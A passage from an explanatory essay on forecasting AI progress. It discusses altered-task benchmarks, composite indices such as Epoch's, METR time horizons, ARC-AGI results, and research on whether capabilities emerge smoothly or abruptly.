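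One can read this as evasion, since Sharma and Chopra designed the benchmark to measure programming in an unfamiliar language and the agents turned much of it into programming in Python. Without that option, GPT-5.4 failed on nearly two thirds of the Brainfuck problems. Someone who holds the heuristics view would expect this, because a generator lets a model stay close to familiar material. The method also depends on an interpreter that runs each attempt and reports errors at once, which much research lacks. A further experiment supports the same reading. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6, a weaker agent, a small library of the generator parts it was missing, drawn mostly from Opus's work, its Brainfuck score rose from 12 to 64.

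The opposite reading is that the generator is itself a general procedure. Human programmers almost never write machine code. They write in a language they know and let a compiler translate it, which is not considered cheating. A generator that produces correct Brainfuck has to encode the rules of Brainfuck, because the hidden tests run the Brainfuck, not the Python that generated it. The agents reused the same parts on many problems. Python was not essential, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with generators in JavaScript and 79 with generators in Rust. Written advice to use a generator left Sonnet 4.6 at 12 Brainfuck problems and raised GPT-5.4 mini only from 5 to 8, so the stronger agents' advantage was being able to build and debug a generator.

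Evasion also leaves too many of the results unexplained. Sharma and colleagues note in their summary that the agents solved Whitespace and Shakespeare problems without generators, and that the ban barely affected those scores. Even with the ban, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems, compared with at most 5 in the earlier study.

The general-procedure reading seems the better guide for forecasting what agents will do at work, because they will normally have Python there too. The evasion reading still applies to problems that nobody knows how to restate in familiar terms, or that have no quick check. It is also unclear how new the method was to the models. Some of those 2,028 public Brainfuck projects presumably contain compilers or generators, and the developers of the strongest models do not disclose their training data, so Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the languages are formally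 out-of-distribution.

The token counts deserve more attention than the headline scores. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet used. It found a reusable method earlier, and each new problem then took fewer tokens. Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns this kind of efficiency, which the percentage of problems solved does not measure.

### Gaps that remain

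Other altered tasks still produce clear gaps, though most of the results come from small or older models, and the tests vary widely in how well they control for difficulty. One mild alteration is to write new problems of the same kind. When researchers did this for GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, some models scored up to 8 points lower, according to research that Sharma and Chopra cite.

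In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) changed facts in a database of football transfers, such as countries' capitals and players' citizenship. They then asked 214 questions about each version, keeping the wording and the steps to the answer the same. This controls for difficulty better than tests in base 9 or Brainfuck do.

GPT-5.4 mini scored 100% with both the real and the altered facts on questions that only required looking up an entry in one table. On questions that linked several tables, its score fell from 94.9% with the real facts to 84.8% with the altered ones. On the hardest questions, which also involved comparing or ordering records, it fell from 77.0% to 58.1%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 94.6% to 89.2% on the hardest questions, a difference of four questions out of 74. For many of the changed answers, the models' explanations cited real-world facts that contradicted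 the table.

The models in that study seem to have had a usable procedure but applied it to the wrong information. The same error would be a problem in research when a measurement contradicts the textbook. But Wang and Liu tested only small or cheap models and asked for a concise answer without step-by-step reasoning, so a large model allowed to reason at length might behave differently.

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues argue in *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) that tests like Wu's leave out the hardest part of counterfactual reasoning, working out something hidden before changing anything. Suppose a program adds a hidden number *r* to its input if *r* is below 5, and multiplies the input by *r* otherwise. If the input 2 gave 12, what would the input 3 have given? The program can't have added, because *r* would then be 10, which is not below 5. It must have multiplied, so *r* is 6 and the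 answer is 18. Accuracy for strong models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet was 25% to 40% lower on such questions than on versions that revealed the hidden number.

That drop is poor evidence for heuristics, because the version with the secret number has an extra step by design. Their training experiment is more useful. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on programs with simple if-else branches, then tested them on other kinds. One group learned from a stronger model's worked solutions and the other through reinforcement learning. These are the shares of questions that the 7-billion-parameter model answered exactly right:

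| Test programs | Before training | Worked solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-else branches, as in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Several secret numbers | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| While loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Reinforcement learning also improved the models' answers to mathematical word problems with a hidden quantity, while training on worked solutions did not. So in this case, what the models learned from reward carried over to a different kind of task. But their scores on while loops were still very low. Vashishtha and colleagues used o4-mini to grade the reasoning and found that the reward-trained models mostly followed the right plan and that many of their remaining errors were calculation mistakes.

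*RELIC*, by Petty, Hu and colleagues, shows a different kind of failure. Its test gives a model a randomly generated grammar, which is a list of up to 500 rules for building strings of symbols, and a string of up to 50 symbols. The model must decide whether the rules can produce the string. No model is likely to have seen the same grammar in training, because so many are possible. OpenAI's o3 scored 70.4% and o4-mini 59.2%, compared with 50% for guessing, and every model fell to about chance as the grammars approached 500 rules. The study came out in July 2026, but the researchers ran the OpenAI models in April and May 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best models now.

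The standard methods for this problem take an amount of work proportional to

number of rules × (length of the string)³

so a string twice as long needs eight times the work. The models' written reasoning grew at first, peaked at around a tenth of the length allowed, and then became shorter as the strings got longer. The GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible, switched from applying the rules to guessing from features such as the string's length. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting". OpenAI hides o3's reasoning, so for o3 they infer the switch from the amount of text it produced.

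Neither view predicts this very well. The models could describe a correct procedure and sometimes carry it out on short strings, but then they stopped using it. A person given 500 rules and 50 symbols would probably also give up, or write a program. The models had only the prompt. A program for the task is short, and given the Brainfuck results, it would be surprising if GPT-5.4 with Python could not write one.

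*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open-ended questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.62%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11%. The questions have no unaltered counterparts, so these scores don't measure a gap between familiar and altered tasks. GPT-5.4 graded all the answers, and half of the score depends on how clearly an answer supports the causal links it draws. The result gives forecasters little reason to change their estimates until someone reports how human experts score under the same rules.

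### What to infer from a gap

How much a gap should change a forecast depends largely on how well the test controls for difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 30-point gap a 90% chance if a model relies on heuristics and a 60% chance if it has a general procedure. The second figure is high because the altered task is harder and models make mistakes. The gap is then 1.5 times as likely on the heuristics view, so seeing it moves even odds to 60:40 in favor of that view. If the test keeps difficulty equal, as Wang and Liu's does, the 60% might fall to 30%. The same gap is then three times as likely on the heuristics view, and even odds become 75:25.

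The result also applies only to one model in one set-up. GPT-5.4 scored 6.2% in Brainfuck, but a forecast of the usefulness of coding agents based on that score would have been badly wrong about the same model with a file system and an interpreter.

When the next generation closes a gap, the heuristics view can explain the improvement as the result of developers training on the altered task after its publication. It less easily explains why each generation would do better at the first attempt on a series of new alterations. The useful scores are therefore from alterations that were unpublished when the model was trained. The agent study comes close to this for GPT-5.4, because OpenAI released the model before Sharma and Chopra published their benchmark. They planned to add at least 40 private problems every six months, starting on 1 November 2026, and perhaps another language each time. If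 they do, forecasters will be able to compare first attempts across generations.

A gap can grow with the size of the problem simply because independent errors compound, as carrying errors do in long sums. GPT-4's 38.6% accuracy on two-digit sums in base 9 implies about 62% accuracy per column, which predicts 15% on four-digit sums. Wu and colleagues measured 14.6%, so the fall is no steeper than a constant error rate would produce. Such a gap can close quickly, because 99% accuracy per column would raise the four-digit score to 96%.

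In base 16, the same calculation predicts 55% accuracy on four-digit sums, but GPT-4 got 9.1%. It also fell short in base 10, scoring 83.4% against a predicted 96%. GPT-4 may have memorized many of the shorter sums, in which case its two-digit scores overstated how well it could add. When accuracy falls this much faster than slips alone would explain, forecasters should not extrapolate from small problems to large ones.

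A model may also have stopped following a procedure and started to guess, as in the grammar test. The length of its reasoning helps to detect this, because a model that is still following a procedure should write more as the problem grows, while one that is guessing will often write less. If the model is guessing, a harness that lets it write and run a program may help more than further training on grammars.

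## Benchmark trends and forecasts that extrapolate them

A forecaster can extend a measured trend without settling what a model has learned, which researchers investigate with circuit studies and altered tasks. If the best scores have risen at a steady rate for years, the simplest forecast is that they will keep rising at that rate until something visible changes, such as the money available for chips.

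There is a good case for extrapolating benchmark trends. Since 2019, developers have moved from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning and trained chains of thought, and scores have kept rising through each change. Forecasters who extrapolated the scores did not have to foresee these changes, whereas Wyeth's doubts about written reasoning led him to expect too little progress. The inputs are also still growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months.

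But this approach assumes that the benchmark's tasks stay representative of the tasks being forecast, and forecasters seldom say so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster extends a benchmark trend and is 80% sure it will reach some level by 2028. To forecast whether AI will then be able to run a research project, the forecaster also needs the chance that a model at that level can do it, which the trend doesn't provide. That chance might be 80% if models learn general procedures, but 30% if they learn heuristics and nobody has trained them on running research projects. Ignoring other routes to the same ability, the forecast is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% in the first case and 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% in the second.

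### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. Its Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's overview. When the same models have taken two benchmarks, their results show which one is harder, so new benchmarks can replace saturated ones on the same scale.

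*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistics. Each model gets one number for its capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *s*, and the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Around that point the score rises almost linearly with capability, and flattens near 0% and 100%. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best reproduce all the known scores.

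One index value therefore corresponds to different scores on different tests. In Epoch's data from August 2025, GPT-5 mini at a medium reasoning setting had an index of 142. It scored 78% on practice problems for a school mathematics competition and 19% on Epoch's much harder FrontierMath. GPT-5 nano, whose index was three points lower, scored 8% on FrontierMath. Extrapolating from these two FrontierMath scores suggests that a model would solve half of the test at an index of about 147, but two models are far too few to fit a curve.

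Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart and colleagues, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's September analysis found that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, it should have risen a little under three points in the ten weeks between the two records, but it rose five. Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI is speeding up AI research, but add that this jump is one data point.

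Epoch also revises the index's scores after publishing them. It initially gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and later raised Astra's score to 169. A change of statistical method in November moved stronger models' scores by only about a point on average, so new benchmark results presumably account for much of the rest. Since revisions can be two or three points, a five-point record is notable but not overwhelming.

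The choice of benchmarks matters more. In Epoch's first figures, Astra scored two points above Fable 5.1 and four above its OpenAI predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain equal to several months of progress. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a rival composite on which Astra and Sol both scored 61, five points below Fable 5.1.

Extending Epoch's line by a year takes the index from 174 to 188. It is hard to say what a model at 188 could do, because the curves convert an index value into expected scores only on existing benchmarks, and such a model would be near the ceiling on most of them. It is similarly hard to say what a model could do at a given point on Branwen's curve for prediction error.

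### Time horizons

METR tries to avoid this by using a unit that people already understand, the time a task takes a person. It has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. For example, a model that completes 90% of half-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 10% of 32-hour tasks has a horizon of four hours. These lengths are human times, and the model might need only a few minutes for any of the tasks.

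In METR's original results, the horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. It had doubled ten and a half times in six years, or once every seven months. Extending this trend in early 2025 would have given a horizon of a little under three hours a year later. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, so this forecast would also have been too low.

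It is uncertain how far the doubling time has fallen. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. A time horizon of 5 hours would mean a doubling about every four and a half months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while 12 hours would mean a doubling about every three months. The comparison is rough because METR enlarged its set of tasks in between. Even 5 hours is above the old trend, but it implies a much smaller acceleration.

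The interval is wide because the test set has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. In its February progress report, METR (2026) explained that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less. A 12-hour horizon therefore depends on a handful of the longest tasks. The larger set released in January 2026 (version 1.1 in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*) helped only somewhat. METR (2026) acknowledged when releasing it that the latest models failed relatively few of its tasks. Stronger models have come out since, and their exact horizons deserve less weight than the 2025 figures did.

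This uncertainty grows quickly in a forecast. A time horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, is 3.8 doublings above the middle estimate of 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach a month in spring 2028. At the same rate, it would get there in late 2026 starting from 66 hours, or in early 2029 starting from 5 hours. Doubling every four months would move the middle forecast up to spring 2027. All of these dates are for a 50% success rate on tasks tidy enough for METR to score, and someone who wants an AI colleague for a month would want a higher success rate.

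### Why scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as they must for a single-number index to make sense. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields, such as mathematics and coding. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated benchmarks as an intelligence-test battery and models as the people taking it. All 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, the pattern that led psychologists to speak of general intelligence in people.

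Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a weighted sum of benchmark scores can account for at most about half of the variation among models, and that this best sum gives every benchmark a positive weight. That share may be partly a result of the method, because few models have scores on every benchmark and Epoch filled the gaps using the scores of similar models. This would tend to make the data look more orderly than it is. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one earlier study of language models found a single general factor, while another found three, covering reasoning, comprehension and language modeling.

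The Epoch essay contrasts two readings of a common factor in benchmark scores. On the "deep" reading, the factor is evidence of general procedures, with one underlying ability that improves everything at once. On the "contingent" reading, the abilities are unrelated, but each new model is better across the board because customers want all of them and developers work on them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both cases.

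Scores in two unrelated subjects can correlate strongly across models because both rise over time. Suppose that mathematics and coding are unrelated, but developers raise average scores in both by 15 points a year. Individual models vary around each year's average with a standard deviation of 10 points, independently in the two subjects. Over five yearly generations, the shared rise contributes a variance of 450 and the individual differences contribute 100, so the correlation is 450 / (450 + 100) = 0.82. Within any one year, it is zero. Epoch similarly warns about its own correlations that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

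Differences between models of the same period are therefore more informative, and they give the contingent reading some support. After removing the main factor, the Epoch essay found a weaker one, barely distinguishable from noise, that went with high scores on agentic tasks and low scores on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this factor were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics. The contrast was still visible in September 2026, when Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra held the record in mathematics with 170 but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

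These gaps are modest. Astra's two scores differ by six points, which is about five months of progress at the overall index's pace, so a company's priorities seem to put one skill ahead of another by months rather than years. The gaps could be small because skills carry over, or merely because every leading laboratory pays for training in every skill. The essay's author gave more weight to the heavy spending on specialised training that Ng also describes, though that does not settle which explanation is right.

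Both readings lead to the same forecast for next year, but they differ on what could break the trend. If one ability underlies the scores, progress should extend to tasks that nobody has thought to test. If developers must fund each gain separately, the index will keep rising for as long as they can pay, but tasks they have not planned for will lag, and a fall in investment would slow progress on all tasks at once.

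Epoch's essay proposes testing whether scores follow the common factor on a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data. This test is hard to apply because nobody outside the laboratories knows what counts as unusual for a model.

### ARC-AGI as a series

Chollet's ARC, now a series called ARC-AGI, is the closest thing to such a test with several years of results. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, runs the series and bases its headline scores on unpublished puzzles (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). It also tests the puzzles on members of the public, and each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two of them.

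| Version | Task | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a rule from a few examples | GPT-3, 2020: 0% | o3, December 2024: 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing power |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder puzzles of the same kind | o3, May 2025: 3% | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026: 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it | Leading models, March 2026: under 1% | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026: 70.3% on the standard set-up, 100% on an adapted one |

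Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), called o3's result a surprising and important jump, because GPT models had taken four years to get from zero to single-digit scores. Five months later, o3 scored almost zero on the benchmark's second version. By December 2025, the best commercial model scored 37.6% on that version, and a system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%, at $30 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize.

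For each new version of ARC-AGI, ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people but hard for current models. If models had started at 60% on a version, ARC Prize would not have released it as ARC-AGI-3. The near-zero first scores result from this selection, so they are weak evidence of whether models are becoming more general.

The first version of ARC-AGI lasted about five years and the second a little over one. When the third came out, Harvey (2026) wrote in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* that AI could not work out an unfamiliar game at all. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models. GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the third version at the start of September.

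The size of that last step depends on the harness. On the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on the adapted one. Many people compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard set-up, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%. The forum user intenex quoted an estimate of around 30% for Sol on the adapted set-up, where Astra scored 99.9%. The gain is very large for two months on either set-up.

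ARC Prize also compared Astra's action counts with those from its tests of about 500 members of the public. With the adapted set-up, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median for people who finished the level. These low counts are better evidence of a general procedure than the score alone, because a model that works by trial and error would need many actions to find the rule. Astra's notes condensed each game into a short code of its own for objects, rules and planned moves.

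ARC Prize concluded that Astra was meaningful progress toward generalisation but not AGI, because the ARC-AGI-3 games are fully predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of the world. Lukas Donkers, a developer of the games, had already told Push to Talk, in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, that a system would have to solve ARC-AGI-3 to count as AGI, but that solving it would not be enough. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus felt vindicated that an OpenAI system was building symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had urged for years. He said the key unknown was how robust that ability is.

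The standard reply to all these results is that each version becomes a training target. Chollet partly accepts this. In posts relayed by commenters in a thread that intenex started, he had expected ARC-AGI-3 to last about a year, and less if laboratories targeted it as they had ARC-AGI-2. It lasted about six months, and he said that the speed of progress would surprise many people. Keeping the test games private stops a model from memorising their solutions, but a developer can still write thousands of small puzzle games and train on those. Counting moves doesn't rule this out either, because it measures practice during the test but not before it.

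ARC Prize's *Results* provides some evidence that success on one version of ARC-AGI does not guarantee success on the next. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3, while Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. The page mixes scores from different set-ups, which may explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. Someone who holds the heuristics view can say that Inkling's skill at grid puzzles was narrow. The results also count against the view that ARC-AGI-2 scores alone measure generality. However, Astra's play remains hard to explain as a collection of narrow rules, even if it learned to play by practising similar games.

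### From scores to finished work

FrontierMath went from hard to nearly solved in less than two years. Leading models solved under 2% of it at its release in November 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's most difficult part. The upward trend is clear, but individual scores can be unreliable. According to TNW, the same announcement first listed Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on FrontierMath, then at 78%, then at 83%. Scores near the maximum are also less useful for comparing models, because two models at 98% may differ a great deal on harder problems.

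Contamination, where test questions or close copies get into the training data, can raise scores without any gain in ability. Private questions reduce it, and new versions of the major composite benchmarks rely on them more. Benchmarks can also have simpler faults. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that of eight benchmarks Epoch reviewed in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

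These problems make a trend noisier. A more serious problem for forecasts is that benchmark designers favor tasks a program can grade, and much of people's work can't be graded that way. The person responsible for a software project, its maintainer, may reject a change that passes every test because, for example, it duplicates existing code or is too tangled to maintain. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. The best score in Anthropic's comparison was 49.1%, for Fable 5.2, which had just set the record on Epoch's index.

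That does not mean maintainers would refuse half of everything Fable writes, since Cognition, like ARC Prize, had good reason to choose tasks that are hard for current models. Epoch's test of its own jobs is less open to this objection, because the tasks were work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave 11 such tasks to six models in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the marking criteria on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the two new leaders of the index also fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

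So the index leaders scored near the maximum on puzzles and olympiad-style mathematics but still produced work that a manager would send back. A forecaster interested in jobs would do better to extrapolate from tests of such work, but most of these tests are too new to show a trend. Their scores can also change quickly. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists 41.3% for the new model and no more than 21.3% for any other in the table. A gap between benchmarks and work in late 2026 may therefore not last through another few releases.

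## Whether capability gains come smoothly or abruptly

Anyone who extends a benchmark trend to 2028 assumes that ability won't jump or stall before then. Sudden gains seem more likely if models learn general procedures than if they learn heuristics. But narrow skills can also produce jumps, and a general procedure can form gradually, so the shape of a curve is weaker evidence of what a model has learned than it seems.

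### Many small jumps under one smooth curve

A language model's average prediction error falls smoothly with size, as in the formula Branwen used, yet some abilities seem to appear all at once. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for both. In this account, a network learns facts, algorithms and other basic skills as indivisible units, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. It learns the most frequently useful quanta first.

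Number the skills from the most to the least useful. The model assumes that prediction calls for the *k*-th skill with a frequency proportional to

*k*^(−(α + 1))

With α = 0.5, the hundredth skill comes up a thousandth as often as the first. A network that has learned the first *n* skills still makes avoidable errors whenever it needs one of the others. If every skill removes the same amount of error each time it comes up, the avoidable error that remains is proportional to the combined frequency of all the missing skills, which is roughly proportional to

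*n*^(−α)

With α = 0.5, a network needs four times as many skills to halve that error. If each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, the network also needs eight times as much data, because the rarest new skill comes up only an eighth as often as the rarest old one.

Going from 100 skills to 101 lowers the avoidable error by about 0.5%, too little to notice on a chart. But a task that depends on the 101st skill goes from failure to success.

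Michaud and colleagues reproduced this pattern with small networks and 500 artificial puzzles, some much more common than others. In each puzzle, the network had to work out whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones had an odd or an even sum. The error on each puzzle stayed level and then dropped, at a different time for each puzzle, while the average error over all the puzzles fell smoothly.

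Results on ordinary text are less clear. The measured exponent for the Pythia models was about 0.083, which means that halving the avoidable error would take more than 4,000 times as many skills. Predictions of most words improved at several model sizes, which suggests that each prediction draws on many skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the skill-based model and suggests that networks learn their skills gradually and in parallel. If so, performance might improve smoothly even on a task that needs only one skill.

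A quantum can be either a narrow rule or an algorithm, so a smooth error curve fits both views of what models learn. This theory also gives people who hold the heuristics view reason to expect surprises, because a language model can fail a task completely until it learns a missing heuristic.

A jump in capability is less surprising if forecasters know which skill comes next. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks during the pretraining of nine open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned copying first and multi-step arithmetic near the end, and the order was much the same across models (average rank correlation of 0.81). They usually learned tasks that combined two skills, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", after the separate skills. The models' internal activity and their progress on other tasks also predicted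 most of the variation in how performance on a combined task would improve. However, the order was consistent only when success meant reaching a fixed accuracy, and no task was nearly as hard as research.

The timing of capability gains seems harder to predict. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that differed only in their random starting point. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, some small models succeeded early, some late and some never. Larger models succeeded sooner on average, and all ten runs succeeded at the two largest sizes. If the same holds for much bigger models, chance could partly determine whether a borderline skill appears in one generation or the next.

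### From memorised answers to a procedure

Grokking is the clearest known case of a network replacing memorised answers with a general procedure. Researchers have studied it mostly in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. With 113 positions, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 113 + 37.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all division problems modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 training steps, it was nearly perfect on the problems it had seen. It solved very few of the others until about step 100,000, and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Someone who stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise. But the rise was less sudden than people often imply, since it took up most of the run.

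The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. For one operation, when the network was trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the typical delay by 40% to 50%. With plenty of data, performance on seen and unseen problems rose closer together in time. For some complicated operations, the network never generalised in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

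Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible sums modulo 113. The trained network represented each number as a position on several circles and added by rotating around them, much like the method Kantamneni and Tegmark later described in language models. Removing the circles' contribution reduced performance to chance, while keeping it and removing nearly everything else slightly improved performance.

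They then looked for those circles in earlier copies of the network and found three phases:

| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Score on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circles form, and the network relies on them more and more | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade away | Rises to nearly 100% |

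So the network had built the general procedure before its score jumped, but memorised answers interfered with it during the long plateau. Weight decay removed those answers. This training rule pushes a network's weights toward zero, which favors solutions that need smaller weights. In these experiments, grokking did not occur without weight decay or a similar pressure. Barez and colleagues describe a related explanation, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one and the more efficient circuit comes to dominate. This is close to Branwen's argument that a network learns a procedure once the procedure takes fewer resources than storing the answers.

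The gradual change inside the model is of limited use to forecasters. Nanda and colleagues could measure it only because they already knew what the finished procedure looked like, and they could not predict when the score would jump. Nobody has a description of how an AI system that can do research would work internally, so forecasters can't look for a partly built one in the same way.

It is also unclear how much grokking happens in language models. The classic experiments show a network the same few thousand examples thousands of times, whereas pretraining goes through most of its text about once. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking on images, film reviews and data about molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed an unusual set-up. Nikankin and colleagues found that Pythia's heuristics for arithmetic lasted through training, with no sign of a late switch to a general procedure.

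*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) reports grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It compares ten copies of the model saved during pretraining. Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the error on related training text had levelled off, and the lag was longer for mathematics and coding than for general knowledge. This delayed improvement came at different times for different groups of data, so the model's overall performance never jumped.

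This is grokking in a looser sense, because Li and colleagues count a text as memorised when the model predicts it well and keeps doing so, which can happen before the model has even seen that text. They also grouped test questions by when the model's answers became reliably correct, so each group's accuracy will almost inevitably rise steeply at about that point. Their evidence from inside the model is more convincing. OLMoE sends each word through a few of its many sub-networks, and after the error had levelled off, different texts began to take more similar routes. That suggests the model was replacing separate solutions with shared ones. But this happened piecemeal, so it gives little reason to expect a large model to start reasoning all at once.

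### Jumps that depend on the scoring rule

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, drew attention to sudden gains across model sizes. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the design of the model might be to blame. PaLM later beat chance on this test with the same basic design and several times the computing power, so GPT-3's failure had not shown a limit of the design.

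Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the sharpness usually comes from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer counts only when all *L* tokens are right, then

accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

As *p*, the chance of getting each digit right, rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the average number of correct digits in a five-digit answer climbs steadily from 2.5 to 4 to 4.75. The share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%.

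Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic of four models in the GPT-3 family by counting wrong digits, and the apparent jump in ability became a smooth improvement. Larger test sets showed that even the small models were right more often than chance, which smaller sets were too coarse to detect. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the answer exactly, and the other gives credit only if the option the model rates most likely is correct. Schaeffer and colleagues also made simple image networks appear to gain an ability suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

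Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that as models grew, they assigned more probability to the right answer even while their scores stayed flat. But they noted that this hidden progress did not let anyone predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply. That objection still has force, because it is easier to find a smoothly rising measure after the fact than to know beforehand which measure to watch and what level of it matters.

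Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their prediction error on ordinary text instead of by size. On certain tasks, performance began to improve only once that error fell below a particular level, even under continuous measures. Forecasters can estimate when models will reach a given prediction error, but they can find the threshold for a task only by testing a model that has already crossed it.

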